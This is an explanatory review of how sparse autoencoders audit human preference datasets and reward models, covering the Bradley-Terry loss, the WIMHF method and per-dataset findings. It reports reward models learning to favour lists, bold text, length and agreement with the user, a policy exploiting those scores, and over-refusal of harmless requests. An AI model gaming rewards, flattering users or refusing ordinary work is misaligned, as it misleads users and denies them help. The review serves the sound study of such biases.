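# Auditing human preference data and reward models with sparse autoencoders

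## Preference data, reward models and sparse autoencoders

Companies train chat assistants in stages. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, then learns the form of an assistant's answers from example conversations. Finally, people read two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they picked. This last stage shapes much of an assistant's manner, including how long its answers are and how readily it agrees with the user. Most of these traits result from many thousands of recorded choices rather than from goals that engineers wrote down, and for years researchers could find them only by suspecting a particular trait and testing for it.

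Sparse autoencoders are small neural networks that rewrite the long list of numbers a model uses to represent a text as a few active features, many of which a person can name. Auditors can run them on preference data, or on a model trained on that data, to get a list of candidate traits without having to guess them in advance.

### Preference pairs

The basic unit of the data is the preference pair: a prompt, two responses to it, and a label saying which response someone preferred. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write a pair as $(p, r_A, r_B, y)$ and split the process behind it into three steps:

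$$\Pr(p)\cdot \Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot \Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

To build a preference dataset, someone writes a prompt, a language model (in nearly all cases) generates two responses, and a person or a model chooses one. If the two responses in every pair are equally formal, no number of labels will show whether people like formality. Movva and colleagues therefore separate a dataset's measurable preferences, the traits on which its paired responses differ, from its expressed preferences, the traits that predict which response won.

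Preference datasets differ in who, or what, chooses the better response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) compares three widely used datasets. In HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers pick the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena, a public website now called LMArena, collects votes from real users, who usually see answers from two different models. Community Alignment aims to capture diverse values by showing four responses at a time to annotators from five countries. Other datasets have no rater in the ordinary sense. The datasets in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu et al., 2023) include technical questions labeled by Stack Exchange upvotes and a set called RLCD, in which a language model is told to write the worse response, so the label is known before anyone reads the pair. In UltraFeedback,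 another common dataset, the language model GPT-4 scores the responses.

### From pairs to a score

Most developers turn pairs into training through a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. They usually start from an existing language model and swap the layer that predicts the next word for a layer that outputs the number. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

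$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over pairs of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$:

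$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

If the chosen response scores 2 points above the rejected one, the formula gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss on that pair is 0.13. If the rejected response scores 2 points higher instead, the probability drops to 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. The reward model therefore learns nothing from what the two responses have in common, but it may learn to reward anything that distinguishes the chosen one.

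The language model is then trained to increase these scores, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the model generates responses and training maximises their score minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same preference pairs but no separate reward model. It applies the reward model's loss directly to the language model, and scores a response by how much more probable it has become than under the starting model, $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$, where $\beta$ is a constant.

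### How a by-product gets rewarded

In an invented dataset of 100 response pairs about baking, exactly one response in each pair correctly explains why a loaf collapsed. The rater knows baking and always picks the correct response. One response in each pair comes from a stronger language model, which is right in 80 pairs, and the other comes from a weaker model, which is right in the remaining 20. The stronger model always formats its responses as bulleted lists and the weaker one never does, but the rater does not care about lists.

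A reward model trained on these comparisons that is too small to check claims about yeast, but can detect a list, can do no better than give a list $w$ points and plain prose none. Its total loss is $-80\log\sigma(w)-20\log\sigma(-w)$, which is smallest when $\sigma(w)=0.8$, or $w=\ln 4\approx 1.39$. The model then gives a list 1.39 points on every subject. A language model trained against this score can gain those points by putting bullets on a wrong answer, which is far easier than learning to answer correctly. A reward model that could judge the baking would not need to score lists, since correctness already explains every choice. Real reward models fall somewhere between these two.

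In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every pair containing a list from a set of preference data and trained a reward model on the rest. Given two responses identical except for a list, the model favoured the one with the list 51% of the time, which is about chance. They then added pairs of otherwise identical responses in which the one with a list was always preferred. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the model favoured the list 77.5% of the time. Adding the same share of pairs for bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. The responses in each added pair differed only in formatting, so the same share of ordinary pairs would probably have a smaller effect.

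A trait can also lose points because of something it is correlated with. Movva and colleagues found that in Community Alignment, a response that stresses environmental sustainability has a predicted chance of winning 34 points lower than one that does not, with length held constant. Reading the pairs suggested that the sustainability advice was irrelevant to the requests. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators call themselves centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues note that features "need not be causal in order for models to learn them," so a reward model may still learn to mark down sustainability everywhere, even for users who ask about it.

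### What targeted tests had found by 2024

Before researchers ran sparse autoencoders on preference data, they relied on targeted tests, which measure a bias chosen in advance. They had good evidence for four biases.

Singhal and colleagues found that the longer response was preferred slightly more often than the shorter one in three datasets. It was preferred 55.7% of the time for web-research questions, 59.6% for Stack Exchange and 63.1% for RLCD. The reward models trained on these datasets favored length much more strongly. Across batches of eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.72 for web research, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD. After PPO, the average web-research answer had grown from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length.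 The share remaining was 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack Exchange.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored a response only by how close it came to a target length. On the web-research questions, a model trained this way beat its starting point in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for PPO with the learned reward. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. The learned reward therefore added little beyond what the length formula achieved. Language models simulating human raters made these comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may favour length themselves, so the experiment does not show that longer answers were better. The length bias was also hard to remove. Balancing the web-research pairs so that longer and shorter answers won equally often cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the reward's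 correlation with length was still 0.62 after balancing.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues built 200 pairs for each formatting pattern, with each pair identical apart from the pattern. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 86.75% of the time. Human voters also preferred bold text and lists, but more weakly, and they did not share the preference for emojis and links. Other researchers had produced one of the reward models tested, OffsetBias, by retraining an earlier model to remove several biases. A bias towards lists was not among them, and the win rate for lists rose from 68.5% in the earlier model to 84% in OffsetBias.

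Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) went furthest towards a general audit in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They listed 23 traits, such as being more truthful or less assertive, had GPT-4 judge which response in each of 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs showed more of each trait, and used a logistic regression to predict the human choices from those judgements. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive traits, although no single trait changed the probability of a response being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. For that dataset at least, a short list of named traits predicted human choices almost as well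 as a large opaque model. The team also found that, on the hardest of 266 common misconceptions, the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a helpful correction 45% of the time.

Newer work has narrowed the sycophancy finding. Bhattacharjee and colleagues judged both how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with a user who is right is no fault. They counted how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one and subtracted how often it was the less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often widest when the user's claim was valid. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment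 annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. Raters do sometimes reward flattery, but how much depends heavily on who they are and what they are rating.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed models to answer either cautiously or with authority and had separate groups of people rate the results. Assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, and crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers than the researchers did when they checked a sample themselves. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that causation could run in either direction, since good answers may simply sound more assertive. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, expected raters to favour phrases like "I'm certain", but such phrases were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). Raters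 marked down hedging, which appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. An open reward model trained on the same kind of data gave plain statements an average of 4.03 points, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. Zhou and colleagues would have missed the bias against hedging if they had tested only for a preference for expressions of certainty.

All these studies depended on someone thinking of the trait beforehand. Even Sharma and colleagues used a list of 23 traits that people wrote.

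### How a sparse autoencoder works

Inside a computer a response is a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. No single number in it stands for "contains a joke" or "refuses the request". Such properties are smeared across many positions at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rewrite the vector $\mathbf{x}$, with its $d$ numbers, in terms of $M$ features, of which only a few are active at a time. One common version has these equations:

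$$\mathbf{z}=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2$$

The encoder on the left subtracts a learned offset $\mathbf{b}$ and computes one number per feature, the feature's activation. The TopK rule keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The decoder in the middle has one direction in the original space for each feature. It adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation, and adds the offset back. Training adjusts $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$, $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ to bring the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ as close as possible to $\mathbf{x}$. Because at most $K$ features can be active for each input, the network gets the lowest error by giving features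 to patterns that recur across many inputs. In trained SAEs, these are often patterns a person would recognise, but the equations don't guarantee this.

An older way to enforce sparsity is to add a penalty $\lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1$ on the sum of the activations, where $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between few features and an accurate reconstruction. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still gives this as the general form. According to *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), TopK is easier to train and reconstructs better.

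TopK gives every input exactly $K$ features, even if fewer or more would describe it better. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to the whole batch instead, keeping the $n\times K$ largest activations across $n$ inputs. Suppose $K=2$ and two inputs have activations (5, 4, 3, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0). TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first input, and 1 and 0.5 from the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 1, so the first input gets three features and the second gets one. This suits preference pairs, because some paired responses differ in half a dozen ways and others hardly at all. After training, a fixed threshold $\theta$ replaces the ranking, so that an input's features do not depend on the other inputs in its batch. Activations above $\theta$ are kept, and $\theta$ is set during training to about the smallest activation that was usually kept.

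### Putting a feature into words

Training a sparse autoencoder produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers collect the inputs on which it is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. Movva and colleagues show GPT-5 five preference pairs with large values of the feature and ask for the concept that most clearly separates the two responses. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) give GPT-4o the passages that activate a feature. Feature 58353 was active on a chemistry calculation, a remark about reusable code and a limit in mathematics, and GPT-4o named it "Calculations and programming".

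Each feature description is a guess from a handful of examples, and it summarizes a continuously varying quantity in about a dozen words. Movva and colleagues test each description for fidelity. A second language model, given only the description, judges which response in each new pair has more of the trait, and the researchers check how well its judgments correlate with the feature's activation. They drop features that fail. A description that passes can still be too broad or slightly off, so they advise reading the underlying pairs before believing it.

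### Three places to attach one

An SAE can take any vector as input, so an auditor has to choose which vectors to use, and that choice determines what the audit can detect.

One option is to analyze the text of the responses. A separate embedding model turns each response in a pair into a vector, the auditor subtracts one vector from the other, and the SAE breaks down the difference. This shows how the responses in a dataset differ and, with preference labels, which differences are associated with being preferred. The method doesn't require a reward model, and finding the differences doesn't require labels. However, it can only find differences that the embedding captures. Movva and colleagues, who use this method, exclude mathematics and coding questions because an embedding is unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct.

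Researchers can also apply an SAE to a reward model's activations, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next while the model processes a response, to find what raises or lowers the score. Sun and colleagues attach ready-made SAEs to existing reward models. Zhang, Shi and colleagues build the SAE into a new reward model. Its score is $\sum_i z_i w_i$, the sum of each feature's activation times a learned weight, so anyone can see which features produced it.

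The remaining place to apply an SAE is the language model that the preference data are meant to improve. An SAE trained on its activations can show what the model represents. If the auditor compares the model before and after preference training, the SAE can also show which features the training strengthened or weakened. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* similarly uses SAEs to study a different kind of learning, how a language model comes to handle two languages.

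Findings about preference data, a reward model or a language model do not reliably carry over to the others. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues deleted every pair containing bold text from their preference data, but the reward model trained on the remaining pairs still favoured bold in 57.5% of 200 test pairs. That is only about two standard errors from chance, but an audit of the training pairs would have found no bold text at all. The language model they then trained, Llama-3-8B, already used plenty of bold and lists before DPO training. DPO made it use more, even when the scores came from the reward model trained on the cleaned data. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began.

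## How a preference dataset is broken into named features

Movva and colleagues' method, WIMHF (*What's In My Human Feedback?*), has three steps. Steps 1 and 2 use only the paired responses and produce a list of measurable preferences, each with a short description. Step 3 adds the labels and uses a regression to estimate which of these traits predict the winner, and so which preferences the dataset expresses.

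Because labels are used only in the last step, a developer can run the first two steps before paying for labels, the expensive part of a preference dataset. If the list of features covers tone, formatting and refusals but not religious versus secular values, the developer can sample different responses. Movva and colleagues also train the SAE on pairs that raters called ties, since these still show how two responses can differ, but they leave ties out of the regression.

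In 2025, some of the WIMHF researchers had already published a general method for finding hypotheses in text, which *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) summarises. The method encodes documents with an SAE, selects the features that best predict some outcome, and has a language model describe only those. WIMHF does the description step earlier, so every feature gets a description whether or not it predicts raters' preferences.

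### Which pairs go in

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets. Besides HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, they used PRISM, in which people discuss contentious subjects with 21 different models; pairs of Reddit comments; PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety; and the preference data used to train the open Tulu 3 models. They dropped non-English prompts and the few conversations longer than 2,048 tokens, and kept a Reddit pair only if the winning comment had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser. They randomly chose which response in each pair to label A, which matters for interpreting the results.

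They also removed requests with objectively correct answers, since embeddings rarely capture correctness. Two answers to 17 × 23, one ending with 391 and the other with 381, have almost identical embeddings. A regression on them would attribute raters' preference for correct answers to whatever visible trait tends to accompany those answers, much as the small reward model in the baking example credited lists. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the requests, and ambiguous cases stayed in. One line in the paper's appendix states that subjective pairs were removed instead, but this contradicts the main text and is probably a mistake. Because of this filter, the audit cannot show whether raters reward tidy-looking code that fails to run.

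### Step 1: features of the difference

The embedding model is OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which gives 1,536 numbers per response, and the SAE's input is the difference:

$$\mathbf{e}_\Delta=\mathbf{e}_A-\mathbf{e}_B$$

Two answers about a cheap weekend in Rome share the city, the budget and much of their vocabulary. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's cancels most of that, so the result mainly reflects how the answers differ. Movva and colleagues also tried giving a regression both embeddings side by side, but it predicted the preferred answer less well than the difference did.

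They then train a separate BatchTopK SAE on these differences for each dataset, with $M=32$ features and an average of $K=4$ active per pair.

Most SAEs allow only activations of zero or above, which is a problem when comparing two responses. Suppose the direction $\mathbf{d}$ stands for emojis. If response A has the emojis, $\mathbf{e}_\Delta$ contains $+\mathbf{d}$, and if response B has them, it contains $-\mathbf{d}$. A feature that cannot go negative can represent only the first case, so when its activation is zero, the auditor can't tell whether the responses are alike in this respect or B has the emojis. Movva and colleagues found that such SAEs learn redundant pairs of features, one for a trait in A and another for the same trait in B, so they let activations take either sign. A positive $z_j$ means that response A has more of trait $j$, a negative $z_j$ means that response B has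 more, and zero means that the trait does not separate the two.

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) makes the same change to SAEs trained on language models' activations, keeping the feature activations with the largest absolute value. In sentence pairs that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", a single feature was positive for one word and negative for the other. The paper also reports better reconstruction than with ordinary TopK. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that signed features reconstructed language and vision models' activations worse, although the learned set of features was more stable. The argument for signs is stronger with preference pairs because it doesn't depend on how a model stores concepts. Swapping A and B turns $\mathbf{e}_\Delta$ into exactly $-\mathbf{e}_\Delta$, and the order is random, so every trait appears in both directions about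 equally often.

Thirty-two is very few features for an SAE. SAEs trained on a language model's activations need tens of thousands because they have to cover everything in an enormous body of text, but two answers to the same prompt differ in far fewer ways. An earlier workshop version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the preference signal that embeddings could predict in six datasets. For the full paper, Movva and colleagues tried 16, 32, 64 and 128 features. The share that had a reliable description and did not duplicate another feature fell from 39.3% at 32 features to 29.2% at 128, and the larger SAEs predicted the labels no better.

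A larger SAE still finds more distinct features in total. On Community Alignment, 24 of 32 features were distinct, compared with 72 of 128. Movva and colleagues call the choice of size a judgment call, and they expect more varied datasets to need a larger $M$ and very long responses a larger $K$. The choice also depends partly on how long a list someone is willing to read, and an auditor looking for rare traits has a reason to choose a larger $M$.

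The training loss has one more unusual part, which comes from a design called the Matryoshka SAE, after the nested dolls:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_8+\mathcal{L}_{32},\qquad \mathcal{L}_q=\Big\lVert \mathbf{e}_\Delta-\Big(\mathbf{b}+\sum_{j\le q}z_j\mathbf{d}_j\Big)\Big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the decoder direction of feature $j$ and $\mathbf{b}$ is the learned offset. The loss includes the reconstruction error twice, once using only the first 8 features and once using all 32. The first 8 must give a passable reconstruction on their own, which pushes them towards broad differences, such as whether a response engages with the request at all. The other 24 affect only $\mathcal{L}_{32}$, so they can specialise. Without the 8-feature term, an SAE with spare features may split a broad trait like formatting into separate features for headings, bold text and numbered lists. Movva and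 colleagues add that the nested loss makes the results less sensitive to the exact values of $M$ and $K$.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) ran into the same splitting problem in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, in an audit that uses SAEs on a language model's activations. They kept a large SAE and then grouped the features that tend to be active together.

### Step 2: from feature to description

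After step 1, the auditor has a table with one row per pair and 32 columns of numbers, one for each feature. To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs from the top 5% of that feature's values. It is instructed to describe something concrete that could be true of a single response, which excludes vague descriptions like "is helpful" and comparisons between responses.

The description must also be about response A, even if that requires a negation. This is why the lists contain odd entries such as "doesn't emphasize tech solutions", with a win-rate change of +19 points in Community Alignment. That feature happened to be positive when response B talked about technology. The entry means the same as "emphasizes tech solutions" at −19 points.

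Movva and colleagues repeat this with different draws until each feature has five candidate descriptions, and then score each one for fidelity. The judge, GPT-5-mini, reads 300 new pairs on which the feature is active and answers +1 if the description $d$ fits response A better, −1 if it fits response B better and 0 if it fits neither. With $A_i(d)$ for the answer on pair $i$ and $z_{ij}$ for the activation of feature $j$ on that pair,

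$$\mathrm{fidelity}(d)=\operatorname*{corr}_{1\le i\le 300}\big(z_{ij},\,A_i(d)\big)$$

Suppose four pairs have activations 2, 1, −1.5 and −0.5. If the judge answers +1, +1, −1 and 0, the correlation is 0.95, and the description appears to be close to what the feature tracks. If the judge answers +1, −1, 0 and +1 when given a vaguer description, the correlation is 0.06. The candidate with the highest fidelity becomes the feature's description. For 32 features with five candidates each, this takes 48,000 judgments per dataset.

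Step 2 ends by filtering the descriptions with a significance test. If all 32 were worthless, a test at the usual 5% level would still pass one or two by chance. Movva and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a description must have $p<0.05/32\approx0.0016$ to pass.

With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass this filter, and a description at that level accounts for only about 3% of the variation in its feature. Correcting for all 160 candidates would raise the threshold to about 0.21. The filter removes only descriptions that have no detectable connection with their feature, so an auditor should check a description's fidelity score before relying on it, even if it passed. The paper also doesn't describe testing the winning candidate on a fresh set of pairs, so the best of five scores is probably a little too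 high.

The five pairs used to describe a feature come from the extreme end of its activations, so the description may fit weaker cases badly. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more typical method, in which the language model is given examples from across the whole range of activations. WIMHF's fidelity test partly makes up for using only extreme examples, because it draws on every pair where the feature is active, however weakly. But it excludes pairs where the activation is zero. Only about four features are active per pair, so a response may use lists while the feature named "uses lists" is inactive, and the fidelity test would not detect the miss.

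### Step 3: which traits predict the winner

Each surviving feature then gets its own logistic regression:

$$\Pr(y=1)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

Here $y=1$ means that the rater preferred response A, $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count between the responses, and $\alpha$ is an intercept. Both $z_j$ and $\ell_\Delta$ are standardised, so an increase of one standard deviation in the feature adds $\beta_j$ to the log-odds that A wins and multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta_j}$. (The paper has "log-odds" where it should have "odds" for the multiplication.) A second Bonferroni correction is then applied over the remaining features. Chatbot Arena has 22 of them, so the threshold is 0.0023.

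Few people can picture a standard deviation of an SAE feature, so Movva and colleagues also report the change in win rate. They fit the regression again with $z_j$ replaced by $D(z_j)$, which is 1 when response A has more of the trait and 0 when response B does. Pairs where the feature is inactive drop out. The change in win rate is the average over the remaining pairs of

$$\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta)-\sigma(\alpha+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

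For refusals in Chatbot Arena this comes to −31 points. The formula compares pairs where A refuses with pairs where B refuses, with no neutral case, so the result does not mean that refusing lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 19%.

Suppose the two responses are equally long, and let $p$ be the chance that a refusing response wins. Then A wins with probability $p$ when A refuses and $1-p$ when B refuses. Because the order of the responses is random, nothing else distinguishes the two cases, so the change in win rate is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. Setting this to −0.31 gives $p=0.345$, so the refusing response wins 34.5% of the time.

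The same numbers give the coefficient. When B refuses, the log-odds that A wins are $\alpha=\ln(0.655/0.345)\approx0.64$. When A refuses, they are $\alpha+\beta\approx-0.64$, so $\beta\approx-1.28$. The odds ratio is $e^{-1.28}\approx0.28$, which means A's odds of winning when A refuses are a little over a quarter of its odds when B refuses. In general, a change in win rate $\Delta$ corresponds to a win rate of $(1+\Delta)/2$ and a coefficient of $2\ln\frac{1+\Delta}{1-\Delta}$. This conversion is approximate for real pairs because they differ in length.

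| Change in win rate | Win rate of the response with the trait | Coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| +19 points | 59.5% | 0.77 | 2.16 |
| +7 points | 53.5% | 0.28 | 1.32 |
| −14 points | 43% | −0.56 | 0.57 |
| −31 points | 34.5% | −1.28 | 0.28 |
| −48 points | 26% | −2.09 | 0.12 |

These coefficients are much larger than the standardised ones, and the difference depends mostly on how common a feature is. If a feature is active on 16% of pairs, always with the same strength, its active values are about 2.5 standard deviations from zero, because its value is zero on all the other pairs. Moving from "B has it" to "A has it" then covers five standard deviations. For example, Community Alignment has a feature for narrative prose in place of lists that is active on 16% of pairs and has a standardised coefficient of −0.37. Multiplying that by five gives −1.85, close to the −2.09 implied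 by the feature's −48 point change in win rate.

Ranking features by the size of the standardised coefficient $\beta_j$, as Movva and colleagues do, gives more weight to common traits. In PRISM, answering only "yes" has a change in win rate of −32 points, about the same as refusing in Chatbot Arena, but it appears in 3% of pairs, compared with 16% for refusing. By the same rough conversion, its $\beta_j$ would be about −0.12, compared with −0.26 for refusing. An auditor who wants to know which features will most affect a model trained on the whole dataset should probably sort by $\beta_j$, and one worried about a rare but harmful habit should sort by the change in win rate.

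Each feature has a separate regression, so the same choices can count toward the estimates for several overlapping features. Chatbot Arena also has a feature for cautious, noncommittal framing, at −21 points, and many refusals are presumably cautious. Adding −21 to the −31 for refusals would therefore be a poor way to predict how a cautious refusal would do.

Comparing datasets takes extra work because each SAE learns its own features. To compare them, Movva and colleagues chose some learned features general enough to apply beyond one dataset. They had GPT-5-mini mark which response showed more of each feature in 10,000 random pairs per dataset, then ran the same regression on the marks.

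### What the length control hides

The word-count term controls for length, because Singhal and colleagues showed that raters in many datasets favour longer answers. Movva and colleagues report that without this control, features that simply measure length emerge as expressed preferences. They call it optional, and whether to use it depends on what the auditor wants to know.

In a hypothetical dataset, raters pick the longer response 60% of the time and care about nothing else. When only one response in a pair includes a worked example, that response is the longer one 80% of the time, so it wins $0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4=56\%$ of the time. The response without the example wins the other 44%, so worked examples appear to raise the win rate by 12 points. After controlling for length, the difference is zero.

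With length controlled for, the regression coefficient for worked examples is zero, which correctly describes how much these raters valued them. But a reward model trained on the same pairs has no length control. Worked examples are in the preferred response 56% of the time, so the model may learn to reward worked examples, length, or both. A developer who wants to predict the effects of training should also run the regression without the length control.

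Raters may instead like worked examples, which make responses longer. The regression can separate a preference for examples from a preference for length only through pairs where examples and length don't go together, such as the 20% in which the response with the example is shorter. When a trait nearly always adds length, controlling for length can attribute a real preference for the trait to length.

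The word-count control is also crude because it treats 50 extra words the same whether they lengthen a 30-word reply or a 600-word one. The regression may therefore attribute part of the length effect to the features. On Chatbot Arena, "gives terse responses" still has a +5 point change in win rate, even though the regression is meant to hold length constant. An auditor could add other controls to the regression, such as which model wrote each response.

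Longer responses activate more features, so if chosen responses are longer, many features will look preferred for that reason alone. Bhalla and colleagues correct for this without measuring length. They compare how strongly a feature is associated with chosen responses in one group of similar pairs and in the rest of the dataset, which cancels the baseline common to the whole dataset. This also cancels any genuine preference that holds equally across the dataset.

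### What leaving out the prompt costs

WIMHF embeds the responses without the prompts. Movva and colleagues suggest that this loses little information because the prompt can often be inferred from the response. For example, an answer that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" implies what the user asked for.

One test of how much the prompt matters compared three ways of predicting labels from embeddings, scored by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The average AUC was 0.717 with the responses alone and 0.722 with prompt and response embedded together. Adding interaction terms, which let the effect of a response's traits vary with the prompt, gave 0.726. On HH-RLHF the interaction terms made a larger difference, raising the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. Measured from chance, that is an improvement of about 18%, compared with 4% on average. Part of the reason may be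 that HH-RLHF contains many requests for harmful help, and whether a refusal is a good answer depends on the request.

Ignoring the prompt can reduce average prediction accuracy only slightly and still hide preferences that matter to an audit. Suppose that refusals win 70% of the time when the request is dangerous and 30% of the time when it is harmless, and that the two kinds of request are equally common. Refusals then win half the time overall, so a method that uses only the responses would show no preference about refusing, even though the data contain two strong preferences that a developer would want to know about. If refusals won 70% of the time on both kinds of request, the method would show a preference for refusing, but the developer could not tell that the data would also train a model to refuse harmless requests.

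Bhalla and colleagues designed their audit around this problem. They run an SAE on both prompts and responses, then group the prompt features that tend to occur together and the response features that shift together between rejected and chosen responses. For each combination of a prompt group and a response group, they measure how much more strongly the chosen response shows the response group's traits than the rejected one. They average this difference over the pairs whose prompts best fit the prompt group, then subtract the average over all other pairs. A large positive value for refusals suggests a safeguard when the requests are dangerous and over-refusal when they are for ordinary advice. *DSPA* (2026) uses a simpler table. For each prompt feature and response feature, it averages the difference between chosen and rejected responses on the response feature over the pairs where the prompt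 feature is active.

Conditioning on the prompt leaves fewer pairs to analyze in each group. Bhalla and colleagues' prompt groups often cover only about 0.1% of the pairs. When they trained a model with DPO and compared its actual changes with those the audit had predicted, the predictions for individual prompt groups had an $R^2$ of 0.58. Predictions from the version that starts from response traits and scans the whole dataset reached 0.9. WIMHF would face the same trade-off, because crossing 32 prompt features with its 32 response features would make 1,024 combinations to test, many with too few pairs to support a conclusion. Movva and colleagues leave a prompt-aware version, perhaps with feature weights that depend on the prompt, to future work.

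## What human raters and model judges reward

Movva and colleagues ran WIMHF separately on their seven datasets. The table shows how many of each dataset's 32 features got a description that passed the fidelity test, and how many of those features predicted which response won.

| Dataset | Where the choices come from | Described features | Features that predict the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a website vote between two models' answers to their own request | 22 | 7 |
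| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries choose among four responses from one model | 31 | 29 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers choose between two answers from an assistant | 24 | 15 |
| PRISM | People from 75 countries rate answers from 21 models, often on contentious subjects | 23 | 13 |
| Reddit | Upvotes separate two comments on the same post | 25 | 12 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | One label combines several judgments of two answers, with a focus on safety | 16 | 7 |
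| Tulu 3 | The mixture of preference data behind the open Tulu 3 models | 19 | 15 |

The counts in the last column depend on a dataset's size as well as on its raters. Community Alignment is the largest of the seven datasets, so the regression can detect small effects in it. Six of its 31 features change the win rate by three points or less, and at least four of those six pass the significance test. The low count for Chatbot Arena is therefore weak evidence that its voters care about fewer things.

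The effects in PRISM and Reddit probably look larger than they should because the data exclude close calls. PRISM participants rated up to four responses at a time. Movva and colleagues counted a choice only between the highest-rated and lowest-rated responses and treated the other pairs as ties. Their upvote rule for Reddit pairs also removed close calls.

### What each dataset can measure

Community Alignment reused PRISM's instruction to start a conversation about one's values, but its responses differ from each other in other ways than PRISM's do. On subjects such as abortion and religion, one PRISM response often gives concrete information while the other declines to answer, and the two also differ in tone. Community Alignment's responses are more alike in style but differ in content, such as whether they bring up the environment or social justice, whether they suggest practical steps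 or a change of mindset, and whether they sound hopeful or critical.

Movva and colleagues think the cause is how each dataset's makers produced the responses. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had up to four different models answer each opening message. The models had different safeguards, so one might discuss abortion while another refused. Community Alignment's makers used one model and told it to write four responses "that represent diverse values".

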